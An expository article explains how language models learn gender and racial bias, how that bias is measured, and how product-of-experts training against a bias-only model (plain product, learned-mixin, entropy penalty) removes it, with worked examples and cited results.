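# Product-of-experts methods for removing social bias from language models

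## How models learn social bias from text, and how it is measured

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words. Developers use such models as generators, which write text one word at a time, and as classifiers, which read a text and attach a label to it, such as an occupation or "toxic". Both kinds learn patterns from their training text, including patterns about social groups. A classifier may recognise male surgeons more often than female ones, and a generator may give Black characters worse jobs than white ones. Researchers call this social bias. They call a characteristic such as race or gender a protected attribute, meaning that the model's decisions should not improperly depend on it. Product-of-experts methods try to remove the bias by multiplying several models' probabilities for each outcome and rescaling the results to sum to one.

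Research on social bias in language models has focused mainly on gender and on English, and there is little evidence on race. *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2023) surveys 273 papers. Gender accounts for 48% of the work and race for 15%, and more than 90% of the papers deal with English.

### Why training absorbs a correlation

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its parameters, in small steps that lower a loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. For a model that predicts words or labels, the usual loss on one example is

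loss = −log p(correct answer | text)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The formula has no term for whether the reason behind a prediction was a good one. Any feature of the text that raises the probability of correct answers on average will lower the loss, so training tends to exploit it.

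An invented example shows how much a classifier can lower its loss by using gender. The classifier has to tell surgeons from nurses, with equal numbers of each, and the medical vocabulary in the texts fits both. If it ignores pronouns, it can do no better than give each job 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If women make up 15% of the surgeons and 90% of the nurses, a classifier that uses the pronoun will give "surgeon" a probability of 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.90), about 14%, when the text contains "she", and 89% when it contains "he". Its average loss drops to 0.38. Loss is the only standard applied in training, so this counts as a much better model, even though it labels nearly every female surgeon a nurse.

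Real biographies produce a milder version of the same thing. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected 397,340 of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by searching for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. The collection covers 28 occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406), and few of them have roughly equal numbers of men and women. The classifier predicts each person's occupation from the biography with its opening sentence removed.

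Women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test portion. A simple classifier that registers only which words occur recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. A recruiter who relied on it to find surgeons would therefore end up with a pool that is

(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 11.6%

female. Across all 28 occupations the gap in recognition tracked the existing gender imbalance closely, with a correlation of 0.85. So the errors fall mostly on whichever gender is already rare in the job, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found in simulations that the rare gender keeps shrinking if each round's correct predictions become the next round's candidates. They also swapped the gendered words in each test biography and removed the first name. That alone changed the predicted occupation for 5.5% of the biographies, and for 12.2% with a classifier that used averaged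 word vectors.

### Why deleting names and pronouns does not suffice

To remove obvious signs of gender, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, all forms of "he" and "she", and the titles Mr, Mrs and Ms, then retrained their classifiers. Accuracy stayed roughly the same and the gaps shrank, so the step is worthwhile. But some occupations kept very large gaps, and the correlation between an occupation's gap and its gender imbalance fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

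To see how much gender information remained in the scrubbed text, they trained a second kind of classifier to guess gender from it. They gave it equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, so that occupation gave no clue to gender and random guessing would score 50%. It scored 65.5% with the simple word-based method and 68.2% with a neural network. The most informative words were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The occupation classifier also used these words, and the version trained without pronouns put more weight on "women" than the version trained with them.

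Such words are proxies, features that are not the protected attribute but reveal it. Dialect can do the same for race. A plot of the whole vocabulary showed far too many words with some correlation to gender to delete them all, and hundreds of weak clues add up. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare scrubbing to a blind orchestra audition in which the jury can still hear the candidate's shoes behind the curtain. Some of these words also carry legitimate information, since "women" in a doctor's biography may well refer to the patients.

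### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the moment bias appears

Developers train modern language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of unlabelled general text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as labelled examples for a classifier or instructions and preferred answers for an assistant. A debiasing method applied during fine-tuning therefore starts with a model that has already learned associations from pretraining.

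van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, watched those associations form. They trained a small recurrent network, an older design, on about 90 million words of Wikipedia, passed over the text 40 times and saved copies along the way. In each copy they looked at the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the model, and asked how well a simple classifier could separate male from female words. During roughly the first third of the first pass, information about gender had no fixed place. Then a single position in the list began to take it over, and after about four passes that one number separated male from female words with around 90% accuracy. It mostly marked female words, while the information about male words stayed spread over the rest.

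Job titles moved along this gender axis at different speeds. "Nurse", which occurs 783 times in the text, acquired its female association earlier than "receptionist", which occurs 66 times, although both ended up strongly female. van der Wal and colleagues suspect that frequency explains the difference. Early in training, a job title's frequency was the best predictor of its bias. Later, frequency became a weaker predictor, and the correlation between bias and American labour statistics rose to about 0.4, even though the model never saw those statistics. These results come from one small model, so the exact phases may not carry over to large ones.

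The timing was different in a larger model. In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) followed Pythia-6.9b, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, through pretraining and asked it for the gender of people in sentences where a pronoun makes the gender clear. Its performance on "male" and "female" answers diverged only after about 80,000 training steps. Stopping there would have lowered accuracy on a standard word-prediction test by 1.7% and their measure of unfairness by 92.5%. They concede that early stopping works around the bias without treating it. With sentences of this kind, bias can be defined more precisely as falling back on a learned association when the context already gives the person's gender. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) adopts this definition for a Dutch model.

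The bias a model learns in pretraining largely mirrors its data. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) examined Dolma, the openly published training text of the model OLMo 7B, and found that only 28 of 220 occupations appear more often with female words than with male ones. The paper scored the distance from an even split, where 0 is perfectly even, at 0.25 for the data and 0.35 for text that the pretrained model wrote. After fine-tuning, the final assistant version over-represented women in most occupations, but the traditionally male jobs remained the least female.

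The newer OLMo 3 behaves similarly. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had it write stories about workers whose gender the prompt did not specify. Relative to the pretrained model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the first stage of fine-tuning, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. The ranking of jobs by these odds persisted through all three stages. Compared with artists, the odds of a female character were about eight times as high for secretaries and less than a hundredth as high for carpenters. A model can therefore write about women more often overall while keeping the same occupational stereotypes.

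Word counts did not explain the shift. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% in the first-stage fine-tuning data, and mentions of the 15 occupations in the test leaned male. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) similarly reports that speech translation models' choice of gender did not follow the frequencies of individual terms in the training data. Skewed text is the main source of the bias, but rebalancing word counts will probably not reliably remove it.

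### Dataset shortcuts are a different problem

Some of the tools for removing social bias come from work on dataset shortcuts, which are surface patterns that predict the label in the training data but not in general. These patterns can have nothing to do with social groups. For example, a model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another may learn that the word "not" signals a contradiction, because the people who wrote the training examples often used it in contradictions. One such tool is debiased focal loss, which gives less weight to examples on which an auxiliary bias detector is confident and correct. Its inventors wanted language-understanding models to perform well on data unlike the training data, and *BLIND* (2022) later adapted it to social bias.

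Shortcuts and social bias need different tests. A model that relies on a shortcut loses accuracy on new data where the pattern no longer holds, and a successful repair restores that accuracy. Gender, by contrast, predicts who is a surgeon in the test biographies just as it does in the training ones, and a model that uses it may be more accurate overall. Accuracy on new data is therefore a poor measure of this kind of bias, because the objection concerns who bears the errors. A method's success against shortcuts is a reason to try it on social bias, but it is little evidence that the method will work there.

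### Measures for classifiers

The true-positive-rate gap is the difference between groups in how often the classifier correctly recognises members of a class. For the surgeons above, the gap for women is 54.5% − 71% = −16.5 percentage points. This measure suits cases where the label brings an opportunity. Where the label does harm, it is more informative to compare each group's false-positive rate, the share of negative cases that the classifier wrongly flags. If a toxicity filter flags 90 of 1,000 harmless tweets from one group and 30 of 1,000 from another, the rates are 9% and 3%.

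More general criteria compare the prediction, the truth and the protected attribute. Course slides from the University of Toronto introduce them with an advertiser who decides from browsing history whether to show somebody an advertisement for software engineers. With invented numbers, the outcome might look like this:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 100 |
| Software engineers | 50 | 20 |
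| Engineers who see the advertisement | 40 | 16 |
| Other users who see it | 10 | 16 |

Independence requires that the prediction not depend on the group. It fails because 50% of the men and 32% of the women see the advertisement. Separation requires that the prediction not depend on the group among people with the same true label. It holds because 80% of the engineers and 20% of the others see the advertisement in both groups. Sufficiency requires that people with the same prediction be equally likely to be engineers in both groups. It fails because 80% of the men who see the advertisement are engineers, compared with 50% of the women who see it.

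Whenever the groups differ in their true share of engineers, a classifier that makes any mistakes cannot satisfy both separation and sufficiency. Calling a model "fair" is therefore incomplete without naming the criterion. The gap in true-positive rates measures one half of separation, and the gap in false-positive rates measures the other half.

### Measures for generated text

Generated text has no single correct label, so researchers compare the probabilities a model gives to different continuations. StereoSet, by Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), contains 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion, written and checked by American crowdworkers. One item is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (its opposite) and "fish" (nonsense). The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotype a higher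 probability than its opposite. A score of 50 counts as unbiased.

A model that chooses at random would also score 50, so the test includes a nonsense option, and a second score measures how often the model ranks a meaningful option above it. In the 2020 results, RoBERTa-base had a nearly perfect stereotype score of 50.5 but only 68.2 on the second score, while GPT-2 large, a much better language model, had 60.1 and 88.3. Some items are debatable. Nadeem and colleagues concede that, by their definition, an ideal model has no preference between a chef who makes delicious food and one who makes disgusting food.

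Regard measures how a text makes a person look to others. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* because sentiment analysis, which rates how positive the language is, fails to capture this in sentences such as "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years", which two standard tools rated neutral. Human ratings of sentiment and regard had a correlation of 0.95 for descriptions of how people see someone, but only 0.70 for descriptions of jobs. Gadhia and colleagues score regard by subtracting the negative share from the positive share, so a set of stories about one group rated 60% positive and 10% negative scores 0.5. If stories about another group score 0.3, the gap between the groups is 0.2.

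Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average loss per word, so a model that gives every actual next word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Perplexity should be reported with any bias score, because a method can remove bias by ruining the model's predictions. Van der Wal and colleagues removed gender information from their network's embeddings in repeated rounds. The first three rounds reduced the bias with little increase in perplexity, but the predictions got worse from the fourth round on.

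### Two places to intervene

Product-of-experts methods act either during training or on the output. In methods that act during training, a bias-only model predicts the label from the unwanted pattern alone. The main model trains together with it and so gains little by repeating that pattern, and the developers then discard the bias-only model. Gupta and colleagues single out the use of expert models during training as particularly promising. Methods that act on the output leave the large model unchanged and keep two small models running alongside it, an expert trained on wanted text and an anti-expert trained on unwanted text. The difference between their predictions is used to correct the large model's probabilities at each word.

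## How training against a bias-only model works

The product of experts is older than its use against bias. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, described it as a way to build a good model of complicated data, such as images of handwritten digits, out of many simple models. Hinton calls the simple models experts. With two of them, the combined probability of an outcome c is the product of theirs, divided by the total of such products over all outcomes k:

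p(c) = p₁(c) · p₂(c) / Σₖ p₁(k) · p₂(k)

### Multiplying instead of averaging

The more familiar way to combine models is to average their probabilities, which gives a mixture. Suppose one model detects that a biography is about medicine and gives surgeon 48%, nurse 48% and lawyer 4%. A second detects an advanced degree and gives surgeon 48%, nurse 4% and lawyer 48%. Averaging them gives 48% surgeon, 26% nurse and 26% lawyer, so surgeon is no more likely than under either model alone. Multiplying them and rescaling gives 86% surgeon, 7% nurse and 7% lawyer. Any one expert in a product can nearly rule out an outcome by giving it a very low probability, so the likely outcomes are those that every expert considers plausible. Hinton's example for language is a set of experts that each cover one rule, such as tense agreement or the placing of size adjectives before colour adjectives.

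Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms:

log p(c) = log p₁(c) + log p₂(c) − a constant

The constant is the same for every outcome and only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. A neural classifier already works on this log scale. It produces a raw score, or logit, for each outcome, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Adding the logits of two classifiers and applying softmax to the sums therefore gives their product of experts.

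Rescaling was the hard part for Hinton because the total runs over every possible image. A classifier of biographies sums over only 28 occupations, so this difficulty disappears. More important for debiasing, Hinton's experts train together and learn little from data that the combination already models well. If one expert already accounts for a pattern, there is little benefit in the others learning it. Hinton kept all the experts after training, but the debiasing methods discard one, along with the pattern it accounts for.

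### The recipe

Three papers proposed this idea at about the same time: *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019), *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) and *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019). All three targeted dataset shortcuts. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, and the bias-only model sees only the second. Since it cannot compare the two, most of its correct answers must come from telltale words such as "not". To apply the method to gender bias in biographies, developers would give the bias-only model just the person's gender and have it predict the occupation.

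The two-stage version has four steps:

1. Train the bias-only model on the biased features, with the ordinary loss.
2. Freeze it, so that its parameters no longer change.
3. For each training example, multiply the two models' probabilities, compute the loss on the product, and use that loss to update the main model.
4. Discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

He and colleagues call step 3 fitting the residual, the residual being whatever the first model leaves unexplained. They also split the loss into parts, which makes its effect easier to see. Write b for the bias-only model's probabilities and p for the main model's. Leaving out a term that the main model cannot influence, the loss on one example is

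loss = −log p(correct answer) + log Σₖ b(k) · p(k)

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is a penalty that grows as the main model puts more probability on the same answers as the bias-only model. The main model can still agree with the bias-only model, but only where doing so lowers the first term more than it raises the second.

### One pronoun, worked through

Suppose that among biographies with "she", 90% belong to nurses and 10% to surgeons, and that the rest of the text fits both jobs equally well. The bias-only model has learned this and assigns a probability of 0.9 to nurse and 0.1 to surgeon. The main model has learned nothing yet and assigns 0.5 to each. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each job and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 0.9 for nurse and 0.1 for surgeon.

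The main model's next update depends on the gradient, which is how much the loss changes when a logit rises slightly. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a negative gradient on the nurse logit makes "nurse" more probable. With the usual loss, this gradient is the predicted probability of "nurse", minus 1 if the person is a nurse. Ordinary training uses the main model's own prediction, 0.5, while a product of experts uses the combined prediction, 0.9.

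| Gradient on the main model's nurse logit | Biography of a nurse | Biography of a surgeon | Average over all "she" biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| With the bias-only model | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |

Each average weights the two cases by how often they occur. In ordinary training the average is −0.4, which keeps raising the nurse logit until the model gives every woman a 90% chance of being a nurse. With the bias-only model the average is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so training neither raises nor lowers the logit, and the main model can't reduce its loss by using the pronoun.

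If the main model also moved to 0.9 and 0.1, the total loss would rise from 0.33 to 0.45. The product would include the pronoun's effect twice and give nurse 98.8%. The ordinary loss would fall by 0.37 on average, but the penalty would rise by 0.49. For the same reason, training counteracts an association that the main model learned in pretraining. If the main model starts at 70% nurse for "she", the combined prediction is 95%, the average gradient on the nurse logit is +0.05, and training lowers that logit until the main model returns to an even split.

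Among 1,000 biographies with "she", each of the 900 nurses has a weight of 0.1 in training and each of the 100 surgeons has a weight of 0.9, so both occupations have a total weight of 90. Reweighting, a closely related method, achieves this balance directly by multiplying each example's loss by a fixed number, which is larger where the bias-only model did badly. In a product of experts, the weights change during training because the combined prediction changes as the main model learns.

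Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, like He and colleagues, describe two extremes. When the bias-only model is certain and right, the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing from the example. When the bias-only model spreads its probability evenly, the main model trains as it would without it. Clark and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the first extreme, which is that the method in effect shrinks the training data. A female nurse's biography may describe nursing very well, yet in the example above it counts for a fifth of what it would in ordinary training. Clark and colleagues would prefer a method that made the main model solve such examples without using the bias, but they suspect this would require finer control over how a model reaches each answer.

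### What the main model ends up learning

The gradient shows that the main model has no reason to repeat the pronoun. Clark and colleagues also give a derivation of what it should learn instead. They divide each text x into the biased features, here called "bias", and everything else, here called "rest". For a class c, such as an occupation:

p(c | x) ∝ p(c | rest) · p(bias | c, rest)

= p(c | rest) · p(bias | c)

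∝ p(c | rest) · p(c | bias) / p(c)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", with the rescaling left out. The first and last lines apply Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a class given some evidence to the probability of the evidence given the class. The second line assumes conditional independence, which means that once the class is known, the rest of the text carries no further information about the biased features.

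Ordinary training approximates the left-hand side. The bias-only model supplies p(c | bias). If the product of the two models has to match the left-hand side, the main model must supply p(c | rest), a prediction from everything except gender. Developers cannot train such a model directly, because they would need a version of each text with every trace of gender removed. Training the product avoids this problem by dividing out the bias-only model's prediction. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) states formally that the best possible main model is proportional to p(c | x) divided by that prediction.

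Dividing by the bias-only model's probabilities makes the result sensitive to errors in that model's confidence. If 90% of the women are nurses but the bias-only model puts the probability at 97%, the best main model gives a woman a 78% chance of being a surgeon when the rest of the text is neutral. If the bias-only model puts it at 80%, the main model keeps part of the stereotype and gives her a 69% chance of being a nurse. Xiong and colleagues prove that beyond a certain threshold, larger errors in confidence make the debiasing worse.

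The independence assumption is false for biographies. It requires that within an occupation, such as nursing or surgery, nobody can guess a person's gender from the text once the pronouns are removed. The gender classifiers of De-Arteaga and colleagues did so better than chance.

Some kinds of dependence matter more than others, and a damaging kind arises when the main model can detect from the text that the bias-only model is unreliable. For example, at one hospital, half the women and half the men might be nurses and the rest surgeons. The bias-only model uses only gender, so it still gives every woman there a 90% chance of being a nurse. For the product to be 50%, the main model has to learn to recognise the hospital and give its women a 90% chance of being surgeons. Once the developers remove the bias-only model, that correction remains as a bias in the opposite direction.

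Clark and colleagues produced this failure on purpose. They started each example with an artificial word that usually indicated the label, and added a mark at the end that showed when the word was random. The bias-only model received only the word. On the examples with random words, the main model assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the class the word indicated, while an unbiased model would have assigned 33%. They designed their learned-mixin method, which learns how much weight to give the bias-only model on each example, to prevent this failure.

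### Unequal occupations

The derivation ends with a division by p(c), the overall share of each class. Clark and colleagues left this division out in practice because the classes were equally common in some of their datasets, the bias-only model could not easily learn the class shares in others, and in one they wanted to remove the class shares anyway.

The biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected include 84 times as many professors as rappers. A bias-only model that predicts occupation from gender will give "professor" a high probability partly because professors are so common, so the main model doesn't have to learn that they are. The main model instead learns p(c | rest) / p(c), which is proportional to p(rest | c). This measures how well the text fits each occupation, as if all occupations had the same number of members.

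Leaving gender aside, a biography's wording might be 20 times as likely for a rapper as for a professor. Professors are 84 times as common as rappers, so a model that accounts for the share of each job puts the odds at 84 to 20 in favour of professor, or 81%. A model that ignores the shares gives rapper 95%. It classifies more rappers correctly but fewer professors, and overall accuracy falls because there are many more professors. This loss is unrelated to gender. A test that compares the accuracy of an ordinary classifier with that of a product trained without p(c) therefore combines the loss from removing gender with the loss from ignoring how common each job is.

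A classifier that ignores class shares can be useful. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) deliberately build one by adding the logarithm of each class's share to the logits during training and leaving it out at prediction. They prove that the resulting classifier minimises the balanced error, which is the average of the per-class error rates. This amounts to a product of experts with a bias-only model that takes no text as input and outputs only each class's share.

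*Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to combinations of a class and an attribute, such as male nurses. The method adds the logarithm of each combination's share of the training data to the logits. For a text about a woman, this term differs from the logarithm of p(c | woman) only by a constant, which softmax cancels, so the method is equivalent to a product with a perfectly accurate gender-only model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the method targets group-balanced accuracy, the plain average of the accuracy on each combination, so the few male nurses count for as much as the many female ones.

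The method maximises average accuracy across groups defined by occupation and gender. This target is attractive for work on gender bias because the accuracy on a group such as female surgeons is that group's true-positive rate. But the method does not force these rates to be equal, so the average can be high even when there is a large gap between men and women in one occupation.

Developers can add p(c) back when the real class shares matter, as they would to a recruiter searching ordinary web pages. In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) count how often each class occurs in the training data and use the logarithm of that share as a separate term. They add this term once to the combined prediction during training, and to the main model's own prediction at test time. They explain that the product would count the shares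 twice if each model learned them separately.

### Proxies, and a comparison with deleting pronouns

Suppose the word "husband" is a pure proxy, meaning that it suggests the person is a woman but, among women, is equally common in the biographies of nurses and surgeons. If developers delete the pronouns and train in the ordinary way, 90% of the women's biographies that contain "husband" still belong to nurses. The average gradient on the nurse logit for those biographies is −0.4, the same as it was for "she", so the model learns the proxy in place of the pronoun, as De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifier did with "women".

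With a bias-only model that is given the person's gender, the average gradient for the same texts is zero, because the combined prediction is already 90% nurse and "husband" adds nothing to it. The developers do not need to know about the word. The same holds for any number of pure proxies, including the hundreds of weak ones that a list of forbidden words would miss. These proxies violate the independence assumption, but this does no harm because their effect cancels in the division.

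The argument depends on two conditions. The first is that the bias-only model has access to the person's gender. If it reads only pronouns and a biography contains none, the main model can still benefit from using words like "husband". Training the bias-only model on recorded gender labels instead of pronouns avoids this problem. The main model doesn't need these labels after training.

The second condition, that the proxy adds nothing about occupation once gender is known, will often fail. Suppose female nurses mention their children more often than female surgeons do, so that 95% of the women's biographies with the word "mother" belong to nurses. The best main model then divides 0.95 by 0.9 and 0.05 by 0.1, and after rescaling it gives nurse 68% because of that word. The same calculation would apply to "midwifery", where nobody would object. The method removes what gender alone predicts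 and keeps the rest, whether or not a person would consider it fair.

He and colleagues argue that the fault is in the relation between a feature and the label, so that relation is what needs repair. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) support this with a different method in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on the same collection of biographies and measured the correlation between the gap in true-positive rates and the share of women in each occupation. Without debiasing, the correlation was 0.76. Deleting names and gendered words, this time including "husband" and "wife", lowered it only to 0.70. Discarding training examples until every occupation had as many men as women lowered it to 0.32.

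In theory, a product of experts that includes p(c) has the same target as training on such a balanced dataset, without discarding any biographies. Orgad and colleagues did not test a product of experts, but they found that when they retrained only the final layer of the model trained on the balanced data, the correlation rose to 0.70 again, because the layers below had kept the information about gender. The loss of a product of experts does not penalise the main model for keeping this information either.

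### Training both models at once

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train both models together instead of in separate stages. Their main model has an encoder, which turns the text into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which makes a prediction from those numbers. The bias-only model is a second, smaller classifier that can use the same encoder but receives only the biased part of the input. Each training step computes two losses. The loss on the bias-only model's own predictions updates the smaller classifier, and the loss on the product of the two models' predictions updates the main model, including the encoder.

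Developers prevent the bias-only classifier's loss from changing the encoder. This classifier improves when the encoder makes biased features easy to read, so letting its loss change the encoder would build the bias into the part that the main model keeps. Because the loss doesn't affect the encoder, developers can remove the small classifier after training and leave the rest as it is.

They give convenience as the main advantage of joint training, and in their comparison the results were similar to those of Clark and colleagues' two-stage product. In principle, joint training is weaker at the start, because an untrained bias-only classifier gives nearly even probabilities. The main model therefore trains almost normally for a while and can begin to learn the pronoun association. Once the bias-only classifier has caught up, the gradient reverses and removes the association, as in the example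 that started from 70%. The two-stage version avoids this problem, though it can also be slow. He and colleagues found that their main models converged slowly, and they trained BERT for eight passes over the data instead of the usual four.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also combine several bias-only models by multiplying their predictions with the main model's. For social bias, one could cover gender and another race. The researchers train the bias-only models separately so that none learns relations between the biased features. But if Black women hold different jobs from those that race or gender alone would predict, neither bias-only model captures the difference, and the main model can still reduce its loss by learning it.

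### Shortcuts and protected attributes

Clark and colleagues distinguish their problem from fairness. They write that work on fairness often tries to erase a feature such as gender or ethnicity from a model's internal representations, whereas the features behind the shortcuts they study are essential to the task and cannot be ignored. A model that judges contradictions, for example, has to understand the word "not" without treating it as proof of a contradiction. Whether somebody is a surgeon, by contrast, does not depend on their gender, so a model could in principle do without that information entirely.

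The product of experts was therefore built for cases where erasing the feature would do damage, but that does not rule out using it for gender. He and colleagues note that erasure is unreliable even when the feature is irrelevant, with gender as their example, and gender is entangled with words that a classifier needs. The mathematics is also the same in both cases. If the independence assumption holds, the main model's prediction depends only on text that is unrelated to gender within each occupation, so the classifier satisfies separation and the gap in true-positive rates is zero.

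Ignoring a shortcut should raise accuracy on new data, but ignoring gender lowers it on the test biographies. Suppose that 90% of the women are nurses, 90% of the men are surgeons, and a biography's wording is 2.25 times as likely for a surgeon as for a nurse. An ordinary classifier gives a woman with this biography a 20% chance of being a surgeon and a man a 95% chance. A perfectly debiased classifier gives both a 69% chance. It therefore labels all the women with such biographies surgeons, although 80% of them are nurses.

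## Choosing and weighting the bias-only model

Developers who train with a product of experts have to build a bias-only model and decide how much weight to give it. Both steps are harder than the pronoun example suggests. The bias-only model may be right about some texts and useless for others, and sometimes nobody knows in advance what the bias is. The researchers who studied these problems were addressing dataset shortcuts, and none of their tests concerns race or gender.

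### Over-correction

The plain product over-corrects when the main model can recognise the texts for which the bias-only model is unreliable, such as those from the hospital where half the women are surgeons. Clark and colleagues tested this with the artificial words on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. In 80% of the pairs the artificial word matched the label nine times out of ten, and in the other 20% it was random. The word is right in about 79% of all pairs, so the bias-only model gives the label it indicates a probability of about 79%, even in the pairs where the word is random.

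If the rest of the text offers no clue, the combined prediction for a random word should be 33% for each label. To cancel out the bias-only model's 79%, the main model has to give the indicated label only about 6%. The actual average was 22.5% because most sentence pairs do contain other clues. On test pairs with random words, the plain product reached 71.9% accuracy, compared with 63.2% for ordinary training and 78.9% for a model that had seen only random words in training.

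### A weight for each example

The learned-mixin, which Clark and colleagues designed to prevent over-correction, raises the bias-only model's probabilities b to a power g(x) before multiplying them by the main model's probabilities p:

combined probability of c ∝ p(c) · b(c)^g(x)

On the log scale, this means adding g(x) · log b(c) to log p(c). The weight depends on the text x:

g(x) = log(1 + exp(w · h))

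Here h is the vector of activations in the main model's last layer before its prediction, and w is a vector of parameters learned along with all the others. The formula never produces a negative weight, which would reverse the bias-only model's prediction.

Suppose the bias-only model assigns a probability of 90% to "nurse" and 10% to "surgeon". A weight of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, which gives the ordinary unweighted product. A weight of 0.5 lowers the 90% to 75%, and a weight of 2 raises it to 98.8%. A weight of 0 makes the two probabilities equal, so the main model trains on that example as if there were no bias-only model.

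In the synthetic test, the learned weight was 0.00 where the word was random and 1.91 where it was informative. The main model assigned an average probability of 34.5% to the label indicated by a random word, which is close to neutral, and accuracy rose to 75.8%. A weight above 1 makes sense for the informative words, because they indicate the correct label 90% of the time but the bias-only model gives that label a probability of only 79%. A weight of about 1.45 would correct for this, so the learned weight was somewhat too high.

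Xiong and colleagues point out that, because the learned-mixin can adjust the bias-only model's weight, it lacks the plain product's guarantee that an accurate bias-only model leads to the right main model. In the hospital example, the combined prediction for a woman should be 50% nurse. Training can reach that with a weight of 0 and a main model at 50%, which is the desired result, or with a weight of 1 and a main model at 10%, which is the over-correction again. The loss is the same in both cases. Clark and colleagues showed that training found the good solution in one artificial dataset, but the formula does not ensure that it will elsewhere.

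### Why the weight needs a penalty

The learned-mixin can also have no effect, because the main model can learn the stereotype while the weight on the bias-only model goes to 0. For example, with the pronoun "she", a main model at 50% nurse and a weight of 1 give a combined prediction of 90%. A main model at 90% and a weight of 0 give the same combined prediction and the same loss.

Clark and colleagues saw this happen on Adversarial SQuAD, a test in which a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage that also contains a misleading sentence. The average weight fell to 0.13, and the method brought no improvement. They therefore added a penalty to the loss:

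penalty = s · H(q), with q(k) ∝ b(k)^g(x) and H(q) = −Σₖ q(k) · log q(k)

H is the entropy, which is largest when the probabilities are even, and s sets the strength of the penalty. In the nurse example, the entropy falls from 0.69 at a weight of 0 to 0.33 at a weight of 1 and 0.07 at a weight of 2. The penalty therefore pushes the weight up, so the ensemble keeps using the bias-only model. On Adversarial SQuAD, the penalty raised the average weight to 5.16.

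The penalty does not favour the correct weight over one that is too large. At a weight of 2, the combined prediction for "she" stays at the correct 90% only if the main model gives nurse 10%, which flips the stereotype. The strength s must be high enough to prevent the collapse but low enough to avoid the flip, and the right value varies widely. Clark and colleagues used values from 0.005 on synthetic data to 2.0 on Adversarial SQuAD.

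They chose these values using test-set results, following earlier work on visual question answering. They call this an important caveat, since the method is supposed to work without access to examples like those in the test sets, so their scores with the penalty are probably somewhat optimistic. Developers working on gender bias can avoid this problem if they have recorded gender for their biographies. They can set some biographies aside, measure the gap in true-positive rates on those, and save the test set for the final evaluation.

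### Results on the original tasks

Clark and colleagues compared the variants on several tests in which a familiar shortcut stops working. In VQA-CP, a model answers questions about pictures. The most common answer to questions starting with "What sport" is "tennis" in the training data and "skiing" in the test data. The bias-only model received only the question type. TriviaQA-CP tests models only on questions about places, which are absent from the training data. HANS contains sentence pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first, which can lead a model to answer "entailment" every time.

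| Score on the changed test data | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Plain product | Learned-mixin | Learned-mixin with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP | 39.2 | 40.1 | 39.9 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 42.5 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 42.3 | 51.8 |
| TriviaQA-CP, places | 41.2 | 40.1 | 44.4 | 41.2 | 47.8 |
| HANS, with BERT | 62.4 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 64.0 | 66.2 |

The gain of more than 12 points on VQA-CP was large for its time, as the best earlier method in the comparison had reached 42.3. The learned weights on VQA-CP also look sensible. The weight was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?", where the usual answer, "no", was correct, and 0.17 for a "How many" question about a picture of 17 birds, where the usual answer, "2", was wrong.

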